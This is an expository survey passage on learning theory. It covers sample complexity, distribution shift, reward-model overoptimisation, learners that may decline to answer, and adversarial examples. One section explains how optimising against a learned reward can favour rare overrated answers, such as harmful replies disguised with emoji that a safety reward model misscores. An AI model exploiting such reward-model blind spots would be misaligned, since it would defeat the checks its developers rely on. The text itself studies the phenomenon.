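Samples of common inputs can determine a low-degree polynomial on rare inputs too. As with parity functions, two different low-degree polynomials can't differ only in one small region. In one variable, two such polynomials of degree less than m can agree on at most m − 1 points, so exact samples at m different points determine the polynomial everywhere. Similar results hold for polynomials in many variables if most of their coefficients are zero.

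A developer who knew that the target was close to such a polynomial could fit the polynomial first and then write it into a network. Berner and colleagues mention this method but note that it is very different from ordinary deep learning, because it fixes most of the network's coefficients in advance.

For some *kernel spaces*, too, the number of samples needed for a given uniform error grows only polynomially with the input dimension d. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. Its kernel space contains the functions built from weighted combinations of k(·, x′) for different points x′, with a norm that limits how sharply they can vary. *The L∞ Learnability of Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Chen, Long and Wu, 2023) studies kernels that correspond to very wide networks whose inner weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights.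 The inputs lie on a sphere and the samples are noisy. With smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid or GELU, a standard method reaches a uniform error of order d^(1/4) · n^(−1/8) from n samples, so an error of ε takes on the order of d²/ε⁸ samples. Halving the error takes 256 times as much data, but the exponent doesn't grow with d.

Chen and colleagues find that with ReLU in place of a smooth activation, the number of samples needed again grows exponentially with d. *An L² Analysis of Reinforcement Learning in High Dimensions* (2021) has similar negative results for two other kernel spaces, including one that approximates the training of very wide two-layer networks. So knowing that the target belongs to some kernel space isn't enough to rule out such growth.

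### Whether real targets are this irregular

Berner and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is about the worst case. They show that every learning algorithm fails on at least one target in the class, but leave open whether such targets are typical. They justify the choice of class by arguing that someone who trains a network knowing nothing else about the target should at least expect to succeed when the target is itself a network of that kind. This argument is reasonable for someone trying to copy an existing network by querying it. It's less convincing for a target like "does this photograph contain a beetle?", because we know a good deal about that target, even if we can't write it down as a mathematical condition.

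The class in the 15-input example also contains some extreme functions. With coefficients as large as 2 in seven layers of 45 units, the spike that a billion samples can miss may be more than 700 million high, while the tolerance is less than a thousandth. Few real targets have anything like this range, and the figure of 10¹⁶⁰ depends heavily on it. If the squares of each layer's coefficients instead add up to at most 1, the output can never change by more than the distance the input moves. Under this restriction, the lower bound for 15 inputs is less than one sample whenever ε is above 1/11,520, so it is uninformative at 1/1024. The upper bound at 1/1024 is about 10⁵⁴, and the true requirement could be anywhere between the two. At a tolerance of one in a million, the lower bound rises to about 10²⁹. Berner and colleagues similarly note that under stronger restrictions on the coefficients,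 the exponential growth appears only at very small ε.

Stronger smoothness assumptions can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Imaizumi (2023), in *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression*, considers targets with d inputs and, roughly, β bounded derivatives. From n noisy samples, a suitably trained network achieves an expected squared uniform error of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)), up to logarithmic factors, and no method can achieve a better rate for all such targets. Halving the uniform error therefore takes 2^(2+d/β) times as many samples. For d = 15, that is 131,072 times as many if β = 1, but only 8 times if β = 15.

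Ordinary training isn't known to achieve this rate. Imaizumi uses a form of *adversarial training*, which replaces each training input with the nearby point where the loss is highest. The usual version keeps the original label, even though the target's value may differ at the new point. Imaizumi proves that the error of this version can stay above a fixed level however much data there is. The corrected version takes the new label from a preliminary estimate of the target, such as an average over nearest neighbours. But the proof requires this preliminary estimate to converge uniformly too, so the network's uniform guarantee depends on a simpler method already having one.

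Assuming a little more regularity would probably not be enough. Grohs and colleagues expect their gap to survive almost unchanged if the targets must also have a bounded slope, though they haven't proved it. The case β = 1 supports this expectation, since with only a bounded slope, the number of samples needed still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. To avoid this growth, a target needs roughly as many bounded derivatives as inputs, or some special structure, such as being a polynomial with few terms.

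The choice of activation function is a more serious limitation of the theory. Berner and colleagues' proof works only for ReLU. *Sampling Complexity of Deep Approximation Spaces* (2023) extends the negative result to networks that use the square of ReLU, where the best possible β for the uniform error is at most 8/d. Many current networks use smooth activations such as GELU, and Grohs and colleagues report that nobody has established a gap for these. The positive results of Chen and colleagues don't resolve this question, because their networks keep the inner weights fixed, whereas training in practice adjusts all the weights.

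Even with these qualifications, the theorem means we can't conclude that a network is close to the target everywhere just because it is large enough to represent the target and fits a very large sample. We would also need to know something about the target that rules out spikes, and nobody has stated such a condition for photographs or text that we could check.

These results assume more favourable sampling than ordinary training provides. Berner and colleagues let the learner choose where to sample, and Imaizumi assumes that the density of training inputs stays above some positive level throughout the domain. Neither covers the case where the training distribution almost never reaches some regions.

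## Distribution shift, or how rare inputs become common

Inputs that are very rare under the training distribution P can be common under the distribution Q of inputs in use. A learned approximation h can therefore fail too rarely under P for testing to reveal it, and still fail often under Q.

The *density ratio* Q(x)/P(x) is how many times more probable an input is in use than it was in training. Suppose it never exceeds C. Then, under the zero-one loss and with f as the target function,

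L_Q(h) = Σ_{x: h(x)≠f(x)} Q(x) ≤ Σ_{x: h(x)≠f(x)} C · P(x) = C · L_P(h)

If the error under P is one in a million and C is 10,000, the error in use is at most 1%. It reaches 1% only if the shift makes every failing input 10,000 times more probable. A shift unrelated to the model's mistakes might not raise the error at all.

A C of 10,000 isn't extreme for long inputs. Suppose the inputs are texts of 1,000 tokens, and each token, given the tokens before it, can be up to 1% more probable in use than in training. The ratios for single tokens multiply, so the ratio for a whole text can reach 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000.

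If the ratio has no upper limit, nothing follows from a low training error. In the 30-bit example, the all-zero function's error rises from one in a billion under a uniform P to 100% if Q produces only the string s. The ratio at s is then 2³⁰. If P never produces s, the ratio is infinite, and an error of exactly zero under P is compatible with any error under Q. A weaker bound survives when only some inputs exceed the limit:

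L_Q(h) ≤ C · L_P(h) + Q({x : Q(x)/P(x) > C})

With the numbers above, if 3% of the inputs in use have a ratio over 10,000, the error is at most 4%. But to apply either bound we need to know how probable individual inputs are under both distributions, and nobody knows this for photographs or text.

### Adding a distance between the distributions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use a distance between P and Q that we can estimate from unlabelled inputs. They also allow the correct labels to differ between training and use, so L_P measures error against the training labels and L_Q against the labels in use. For every function h in a class H,

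L_Q(h) ≤ L_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The distance d(P, Q) is twice the largest value of |P(h₁ ≠ h₂) − Q(h₁ ≠ h₂)| over all pairs of functions h₁ and h₂ in H. It is large if two functions in H rarely disagree in training but often disagree in use, or the reverse. The last term, λ, is the smallest value of L_P(h*) + L_Q(h*) over all functions h* in H. If no function in H does well on both distributions, λ is large and the bound is weak.

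The proof takes three steps. Whenever h is wrong, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so L_Q(h) ≤ L_Q(h*) + Q(h ≠ h*). By the definition of the distance, Q(h ≠ h*) is at most P(h ≠ h*) + ½ d(P, Q). P(h ≠ h*) is in turn at most L_P(h) + L_P(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

The density-ratio bound multiplies the training error, whereas the additive bound adds to it, and either can be much tighter than the other. Suppose Q produces only half of the inputs that P does, each twice as often. The ratio is 2, so an error of one in a million at most doubles. But if two functions in H disagree on exactly that half, ½ d(P, Q) is at least 0.5, so the additive bound is also at least 0.5. Suppose instead that Q matches P except for one input in a million of a kind that P never produces. The ratio is then infinite, but the additive bound exceeds the training error by only about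 a millionth if λ is zero.

One can estimate the distance by training a classifier to tell training inputs from inputs in use. The more accurately it separates them, the larger the distance. For a class with a VC dimension of 100 and a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the formula adds about 0.22 to the bound at 99% confidence to account for sampling error. Reducing that term to one in a million would take more than 10¹⁷ inputs. λ can't be estimated from unlabelled data, because it depends on the labels in use.

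*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a cleverer learner can't remove the need for a small distance and a small λ, even under *covariate shift*, the assumption that the correct label for each input never changes. Its simplest example places closely spaced points on a line. The learner is trained only on the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and used only on the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. Covariate shift holds because no point has two labels. For rules that split the line at a threshold, the distance between the distributions is tiny, and each distribution has a threshold that labels it perfectly. But the training data favour the rule "always 0", which is wrong on every even-numbered point.

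The general proof adds a second possible target that labels the even points 0. Both targets produce the same labelled training data and the same unlabelled inputs in use, so the learner returns the same answer for both, and its errors on the two add up to 1. For at least one target, the learner therefore has at least a 50% chance of an error of 50% or more, however many examples it receives. A similar construction covers the case in which λ is small but the distance is large. A small distance and a small λ together are enough for learning, and assuming covariate shift can't replace either condition.

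In these examples, P never produces the inputs that matter. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that the outcome would be the same if those inputs had some very small probability in training. The density ratio would then be finite but enormous.

They also examine a common remedy, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the inputs in use. They describe two tasks that have the same training data and the same unlabelled inputs in use, and differ only in the labels of those inputs. Re-weighting reduces the error from 100% to almost zero in one task but raises it from zero to almost 100% in the other.

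Stronger assumptions make learning possible, but it can still require many examples. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that even when the two distributions are closely related and the target belongs to a small known class, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the domain grows. In some settings, however, most of those examples can be unlabelled, and learning needs no more labelled examples than it ordinarily would.

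### How optimisation causes shift

Distributions also shift when someone uses a learned approximation to choose among inputs. Developers of language models often train a *reward model* to predict how highly people would rate an answer. The target function is the true quality of the answer, and each input is a prompt with an answer. The reward model learns from answers that an existing language model, the *reference policy*, tends to give. Developers then look for answers that the reward model scores highly, and these can be ones that the reference policy would almost never give.

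The simplest method is *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Let A be any set of answers and p the probability that a single sample falls in A. The chosen answer can be in A only if at least one of the n samples is, so

Pr(chosen answer is in A) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np

Best-of-n sampling makes no set of answers more than n times as probable, so the density-ratio bound applies with C = n. If the reward model badly overrates one answer in a million, best-of-1,000 sampling returns such an answer at most 0.1% of the time.

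If the overrated answers get higher scores than all the others, the first inequality becomes an equality. Best-of-n would then return an overrated answer 63% of the time when n is a million. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n can get worse once n passes a critical value. In one experiment on GSM8K, a dataset of mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the reward model's scores stayed high.

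Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on every method that samples answers and scores them. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's answers. Let K be the ratio of a better policy's density to the reference policy's, averaged over the better policy's answers, so that a larger K means the reference policy covers those answers less well. For any K of at least 16 that the setting allows, there are cases in which the method's expected reward is at least ¼√(Kε²) below the better policy's. If ε² is one in a million and K is 10,000, the shortfall is at least 0.025 on a scale where the maximum reward is at least 1. They offer an alternative to best-of-n that limits how far the chosen answers can move from the reference policy, and prove that extra samples don't make it worse.

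Training the policy itself, usually by reinforcement learning, has no limit like n. Without a penalty for changing, the policy that maximises the learned reward can always give an answer that the reference policy would give once in a trillion attempts. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty proportional to the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the density ratio. With a penalty weight of β, the optimal policy has a known form, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give as

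π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the learned reward of answer y. If rewards range from 0 to 1, no answer becomes more than e^(1/β) times as probable. For β = 0.05, that is 485 million. If the learned rewards have no upper limit, neither does the ratio.

A small KL divergence can coexist with a large density ratio, because it limits only the average logarithm of that ratio. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n diverges from the reference policy by at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, correcting earlier work that had treated this formula as exact. For n = 1,000 the limit is 5.9 nats. A trained policy could have a smaller divergence, about 5.0 nats, while giving a 20% probability to an answer that the reference policy gives once in a trillion attempts. Best-of-1,000 would return that answer at most once in a billion attempts.

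### Low error and high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (ICML 2025) examines when an accurate reward model guarantees a good policy. An agent takes actions in a series of states and receives a reward for each action. D is the distribution of state–action pairs used to train the reward model. The model's error is its average absolute error under D, divided by the range of the true reward. *Regret* here is how far a policy falls short of the best possible one, from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. (In online learning, the same word means a learner's extra loss over a sequence.) The paper calls D *safe* for given values of ε and L if every policy that is optimal for a reward model with error at most ε has regret below L.

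If D gives every state–action pair some positive probability, a small enough ε makes it safe. Lukas, one of the paper's authors, gives the condition in an online summary:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range J / range R) · min D · L

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. Range R is the difference between the highest and lowest true reward for a single step, range J is the difference in total discounted reward between the best and worst policies, and min D is the probability of the rarest pair. The rarest pair matters, as in the density-ratio bound, because a policy can make a pair up to 1/min D times as frequent as it was in the data. Because (1 − γ) · range J can't exceed range R, the condition requires ε to be below L · min D/√2. With a billion equally likely pairs and a permitted regret of 0.1, the error has to be below 7 × 10⁻¹¹. The paper shows that this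 condition is tight to within a factor of √2.

For any fixed error ε, there are unsafe data distributions. A distribution D is unsafe if the state–action pairs of some bad policy, with regret of at least L, have a total probability below ε under D. A reward model can then give those pairs the maximum reward and be right everywhere else. Its error is below ε, but the bad policy is optimal for it. Lukas gives the example of a chatbot whose reward model has learned to penalise harmful answers. Harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space would hardly ever occur in the training data, so the reward model could score them highly with almost no increase in its average error.

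If there are at least 1/ε bad policies and no two of them share any state–action pair, then every data distribution is unsafe, because none can give every bad policy enough probability. For an error of 1%, a hundred such policies are enough. Lukas argues that a chatbot could meet this condition because a harmful answer can be written in so many styles.

Penalising changes to the policy doesn't remove the problem. One of the theorems covers reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and a KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference policy. The data distribution is still unsafe if, for every prompt, there is some bad answer to which the reference policy gives a low enough probability. The reward model can overrate that answer by enough to outweigh the penalty while barely affecting the average error. Language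 models concentrate most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible answers, so this condition probably holds for them.

These are worst-case results, because a distribution counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model exists, however unlikely training is to find it. Lukas says that deep learning often does better than the worst case and that nobody yet knows how many of the failures seen in practice have this cause. The theorems also assume a policy that is exactly optimal for a fixed reward model. In practice, optimisation stops earlier, and developers can collect new human judgements on the new policy's answers. The paper derives exact conditions for safety without a penalty, as a set of linear inequalities on D, but computing them requires the true reward function.

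### Learners that may decline to answer

If a model must answer every input, no learner can guarantee a low error under an arbitrary Q. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (*Beyond Perturbations*, 2020) obtain a guarantee by allowing refusals. Their learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It returns a function h and a set of inputs on which to use it, and refuses the rest. In this setting, which they call *PQ learning*, the learner must rarely answer wrongly on inputs from Q and rarely refuse inputs from P. They assume that the target belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension and is the same under P and Q.

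The Rejectron algorithm first fits h to the labelled examples. It then searches the class for a function c that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the inputs from Q that the algorithm hasn't yet refused. If it finds one, it refuses all inputs on which c and h disagree, and searches again. When the search stops, h is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the remaining inputs. Otherwise the target f would itself qualify as c, since f always agrees with h on the training inputs. The algorithm seldom refuses new inputs from P because it never refuses a training input.

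For VC dimension v and failure probability δ, the recommended setting is

ε = √(8v ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

and the guarantee is an error of at most 2ε under Q and a refusal rate of at most ε under P. In the 30-bit example, let the class contain the all-zero function and every function that outputs 1 on exactly one string. Its VC dimension is 1, so a million examples of each kind and δ = 0.01 give an ε of about 1.1%. Suppose s is missing from the training data and h is the all-zero function. If s makes up 10% of the inputs in use, Rejectron finds that f disagrees with h on 10% of them and refuses s, while still answering every other string. If s makes up only 0.5%, that falls below the threshold, and the model keeps getting s wrong.

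The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows h and chooses the whole batch of test inputs. If the attacker finds one mistake and repeats it thousands of times, the repeats form a cluster that the algorithm can detect. In an experiment with handwritten letters, a variant of Rejectron refused mostly such repeated mistakes, and when training had included only lower-case letters, it refused mostly capitals. But the learner needs a large batch from Q before it decides what to refuse, so the method doesn't suit a model that has to respond immediately to a single unusual input.

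The learner may refuse many inputs in use. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the refusal rate under Q is at most the rate under P plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs. If P and Q have no inputs in common, the learner may refuse everything. For inputs at most Λ times as probable in use as in training (a density ratio of at most Λ), the learner refuses at most Λ times its refusal rate under P, so a rate of 1.1% and a ratio of 10 allow up to 11%. Refusals can also fall unevenly on different groups of people, and Goldwasser and colleagues advise against the method where this would cause harm.

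The number of examples needed also rises, from the order of v/ε in ordinary learning to v/ε² for some classes, which is a million times as many when ε is one in a million. If the best function in the class has an error of η under both distributions, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals below the order of √η, or about one in a thousand when η is one in a million.

Rejectron also assumes a procedure that can find the function in the class with the fewest errors on any dataset, and for many classes nobody knows a fast one. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) proposes a more modest task and solves it efficiently for several classes. A *TDS learner* either rejects Q as a whole or accepts it and returns a function. If it accepts, the function has error at most ε under Q, except with probability δ. If Q and P are identical,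 it must accept with probability at least 1 − δ.

One of their methods compares *moments*, which are averages of products of up to k input coordinates. It rejects Q if any of them differs noticeably from its value under P, and otherwise fits a polynomial of degree k to the training data. The method works for targets that lie between two low-degree polynomials on every input, provided the gap between the polynomials is small on average under P. The squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so if enough moments match, polynomials that are close on average under P are also close on average under Q.

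Moments can reveal a shift towards s. If s made up 1% of the inputs in use, the average of each bit would move by 0.005, about ten times the sampling error in a million inputs. But a TDS learner would then reject all of Q, including the 99% of inputs that the all-zero function gets right, whereas Rejectron would refuse only s. The original definition of TDS learning also allows the learner to reject any Q that differs from P, even if the difference is harmless.

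The running time depends heavily on the class. For rules that divide a d-dimensional space with a flat boundary, and training inputs from a normal distribution, the algorithm of Klivans and colleagues takes time d^(O(log 1/ε)) if one such rule is right in both training and use. If no rule fits perfectly, the time is about d^(1/ε²), up to constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. For an ε of 1%, 1/ε² is 10,000. The error guarantee then also includes a multiple of λ, as in the bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, and no TDS learner can avoid this. Some classes, such as convex sets, are much harder for TDS learners. Without shift, known algorithms learn convex sets in time that grows roughly as 2^√d for a fixed accuracy, but any TDS learner needs time exponential in d.

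Later work extends the method to more classes. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives the first efficient TDS algorithms for neural networks of any fixed depth. These algorithms run about as fast as the best known algorithms for ordinary learning when the training inputs are bounded. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) constructs the upper and lower polynomials for a family of geometric rules. Its learners still accept or reject a whole population.

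*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that, under a stricter measure of success, a TDS learner can also be used to test whether Q matches P. The test labels every training example 1 and runs the learner. If the learner accepts, then with high probability no function in the class outputs 1 at noticeably different rates under P and Q. So under this measure, learning can't be much easier than testing whether functions in the class can distinguish P from Q.

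*Tolerant* TDS learners must also accept small shifts, up to some size θ. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) obtains both these and PQ learners under a weaker condition on the polynomials than Klivans and colleagues required. One of its guarantees limits the error in use to

λ_test + (λ_train + opt_train)/η + η + θ + ε

Here opt_train is the lowest training error in the class, λ_train and λ_test are the two parts of λ, and the user chooses η. If λ_train and opt_train add up to 0.0001, the best choice is η = 0.01, and the two terms that contain η contribute 2%. A more direct algorithm in the same work reduces this contribution.

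## Adversarial examples and what they show about guarantees

Rejectron needs a large batch of inputs before it can refuse any, but an attacker often needs only one input on which the model fails. Such an input is easy to make for most image classifiers. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone finds by searching for a model's errors, usually by changing a correctly classified input too slightly for a person to notice.

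In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples". Given an image and a wrong label, they looked for the smallest change that would make a network give the image that label. They found a tiny one for every image they tried, in every network they studied. On images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced two small networks to 0% accuracy on their training images, while random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused almost no errors. Many of the altered images also caused errors in networks with a different design or a separate training set. The paper describes adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely hit.

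*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that even a linear model has such pockets. Consider a classifier that multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker who can change each input by at most ε raises the score most by adding ε to the inputs with positive weights and subtracting ε from those with negative weights. Together, these changes raise the score by ε Σ|wᵢ|. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. If every weight has size 0.1 and ε is 8/255 (eight steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale), the score rises by 3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255 ≈ 9.6.

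With random signs, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by √3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255 ≈ 0.17. If the right answer leads by 1, random signs would overturn that lead about four times in a billion, so tests with random noise would almost never reveal a problem. The attacker could overturn it by changing each input by less than one brightness step.

For a neural network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input plays the role of the weights. The *fast gradient sign method* of Goodfellow and colleagues computes this gradient once and moves each component of the input by ε in the direction that raises the loss. With an ε of 0.25, which leaves handwritten digits readable, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Later attacks often use *projected gradient descent*, which takes many smaller steps and moves the input back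 into the permitted range after each one.

Networks are not exactly linear, even in the region close to a given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many linear pieces of the network's function, contrary to what Goodfellow and colleagues assumed. But a function made of many linear pieces can still follow a fairly straight trend, so small changes to thousands of input values can add up.

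### Two concentric spheres

With photographs, it is hard to tell whether the training distribution could have produced an adversarial example. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem with an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (earlier titled *Adversarial Spheres*). Half of the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. On each sphere, every point is equally likely. The target function gives the sphere that a point is on, which follows from the point's distance to the centre.

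A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 10 million random test points from each sphere. A search for errors then used projected gradient descent, rescaling the point after every step so that it stayed on its own sphere and kept its correct label. From random starting points on the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

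These errors lie within the training distribution. Each misclassified point is as probable as any other point on its sphere, though the total probability of such points is small. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes that researchers have also found adversarial examples within the distribution of images, so being outside that distribution can't fully explain adversarial images either.

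A simpler network shows how a model can be right on almost every point without having learned the rule. It squares its hidden units, so its boundary between the spheres is an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where z is a rotated copy of the input. The network is right everywhere if every α is between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on a continuous supply of new points, all 500 were in this range and the network had no adversarial examples. When the training set had only a million points, the network again made no errors in 10 million random samples from each sphere, but most of the α values were wrong. (The text gives 325 out of 500 and a figure caption gives 394.)

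At a typical point on the inner sphere, each z² is around 1/500, so the left-hand side of the equation is close to the average of the α values. The network therefore gets typical points right as long as that average is well inside the range. A search can find the unusual points that lie mostly along axes where α is above 1.

Gilmer and colleagues also started this network with every α in the correct range. Further training reduced the average loss but pushed some α values out of range, and after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again. The loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident about typical points, even if it already classifies them all correctly.

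### How far away a tiny error set can be

Suppose a network misclassifies one millionth of the inner sphere. These errors are furthest from the average point when they form a *cap*, the set of all points whose first coordinate is above some height. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shapes of a given size have the fewest points near them.

The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√500, or 0.045. Over the whole sphere, the first coordinate has approximately a normal distribution with that standard deviation. One millionth of a normal distribution lies more than 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the cap starts at a height of 4.75/√500 ≈ 0.21. The first coordinate of a typical point is close to zero, which puts it only about 0.21 from the cap. In d dimensions, with a fraction μ of the sphere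 misclassified, the distance is about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

In three dimensions, a cap covering a millionth of a sphere's surface is a dot at the pole, 1.4 away from any point on the equator. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of the sphere is close to the equator, and a cap covering the same fraction almost reaches it. Putting all the errors in one cap keeps them as far as possible from the average point, so for any model with an error rate of one in a million, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 0.21. By the same formula, doubling that distance would require an error rate of about one in 10²¹.

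Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and their errors were about as far away as the theorem allows. But this comparison leaves out networks whose error rate was too low to measure, including the first network, whose errors were 0.18 away. A cap that close would cover about 28 millionths of the sphere and would have caused about 280 errors in 10 million samples, but there were none. The network's errors must therefore be spread over the sphere in a way that puts them closer than a cap of the same size would be. The theorem limits how far away the errors could be, but it doesn't explain why they were this close.

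The theorem also does not rule out a model with no errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives a different method that learns, from a modest number of examples, a classifier for the two spheres that is nearly perfect even under attack.

### Whether images behave like spheres

The theorem assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, which images are not. Gilmer and colleagues tried to construct an error set for handwritten digits that was small but far from most images. They took the direction in which the images vary most and counted the 1% of images furthest along it as errors. The average image was 6.59 away from this set. A standard network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away on average. An adversarially trained network had a higher error rate of 1.4%, but the nearest errors that a search could find were about 5.0 away. So for digits,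 the error rate doesn't determine how close the errors are, and the sphere theorem doesn't apply.

A classifier can be wrong on an input much closer to an image than typical noisy copies are, even if it misclassifies few of those copies. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, added normally distributed noise to images and measured how often a network misclassified the result. If noise with standard deviation σ makes a linear classifier wrong on a fraction μ of the copies, the nearest error is σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) from the original image, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, that distance is 0.23. A noisy copy of an image with 3,072 input values is typically 5.54 away, more than twenty times as far.

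Neural networks on two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, came close to this prediction for most images. For a picture of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies came out as "miniature poodle", which predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. A search found one at 0.189. (A search for any wrong label found one at just 0.024.)

A theorem also shows that, for any model with error rate μ on noisy copies, at least half of those copies lie within σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error. To raise that distance to 0.5 with σ = 0.1, the error rate would have to fall below about 3 in 10 million. But the theorem is about noisy images, and a network can classify every clean photograph in a test set correctly and still get 1% of their noisy copies wrong.

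Other work tries to prove that adversarial examples are unavoidable. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves that if a class of inputs takes up enough of a high-dimensional sphere, nearly every point in it is close to the class boundary, and extends the argument to images with pixel values between 0 and 1. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026), a review of these results, points out that they can apply even to perfect classifiers. Such a model matches its target function, and a small change to the input takes it across the true boundary. The review also cites a proof that adversarial examples can be avoided if each class is concentrated in a small enough region. Photographs of beetles may well meet this condition, since they fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, but nobody can describe their distribution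 precisely enough to check.

A small change to an input can sometimes alter the right answer, at least as people judge it. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo attacked adversarially trained classifiers by altering pictures by up to 30 in Euclidean distance. For comparison, two ImageNet pictures typically differ by about 130. The altered pictures also changed the judgements of people who saw them for up to 0.8 seconds, whereas random changes of the same size had no effect. After changes this large, the original label may no longer apply.

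### Predictive but fragile features

If geometry doesn't force errors to be so close to images, the cause must lie in the data or the training. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks rely on patterns that do predict the label but that a small change to the input can reverse. With labels y of +1 or −1, they call a function g of the input x a *useful feature* if the average of y · g(x) is positive, and *robust* if that average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each x. Ordinary training favors useful features whether or not they are robust.

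"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) describes an experiment in which small changes to training images made a standard network assign them to a wrong class. The images were then labelled with that wrong class and used to train a new network. To a person, the training set looked mislabelled. When the wrong classes were chosen at random, the new network still classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder test, every image of one class received the same wrong label, so learning the features a person would recognise would lead the network to the wrong class. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify unaltered images.

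*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) attributes some of the success with random classes, at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy, to faint traces of robust features in the altered images. The harder version controls for this because its robust features point to the wrong class.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, produced adversarial examples that contain no such patterns. He searched for changes to images that caused an error in one network but not in ten others trained on the same task. The resulting examples caused the intended error 98.6% of the time in the original network but only 0.8% of the time in a newly trained one, where ordinary attacks succeeded 52.1% of the time. A network trained on these examples with the wrong labels classified 2.5% of normal test images correctly.

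Nakkiran also found adversarial examples in a task with no fragile features. Each image was all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The network was robust after a single pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels.

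In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team agreed that adversarial examples can also be bugs. They said Nakkiran's examples support their account of why attacks transfer between networks, since those without useful patterns didn't transfer.

Later work has kept both categories. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful the fragile features are, arguing that if they were useful, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

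More data should shrink the blind spots that come from a limited sample. It may not stop a model from relying on fragile features, because these lower the expected error and ordinary training therefore favors them however many examples it uses.

### Too little data or too few parameters

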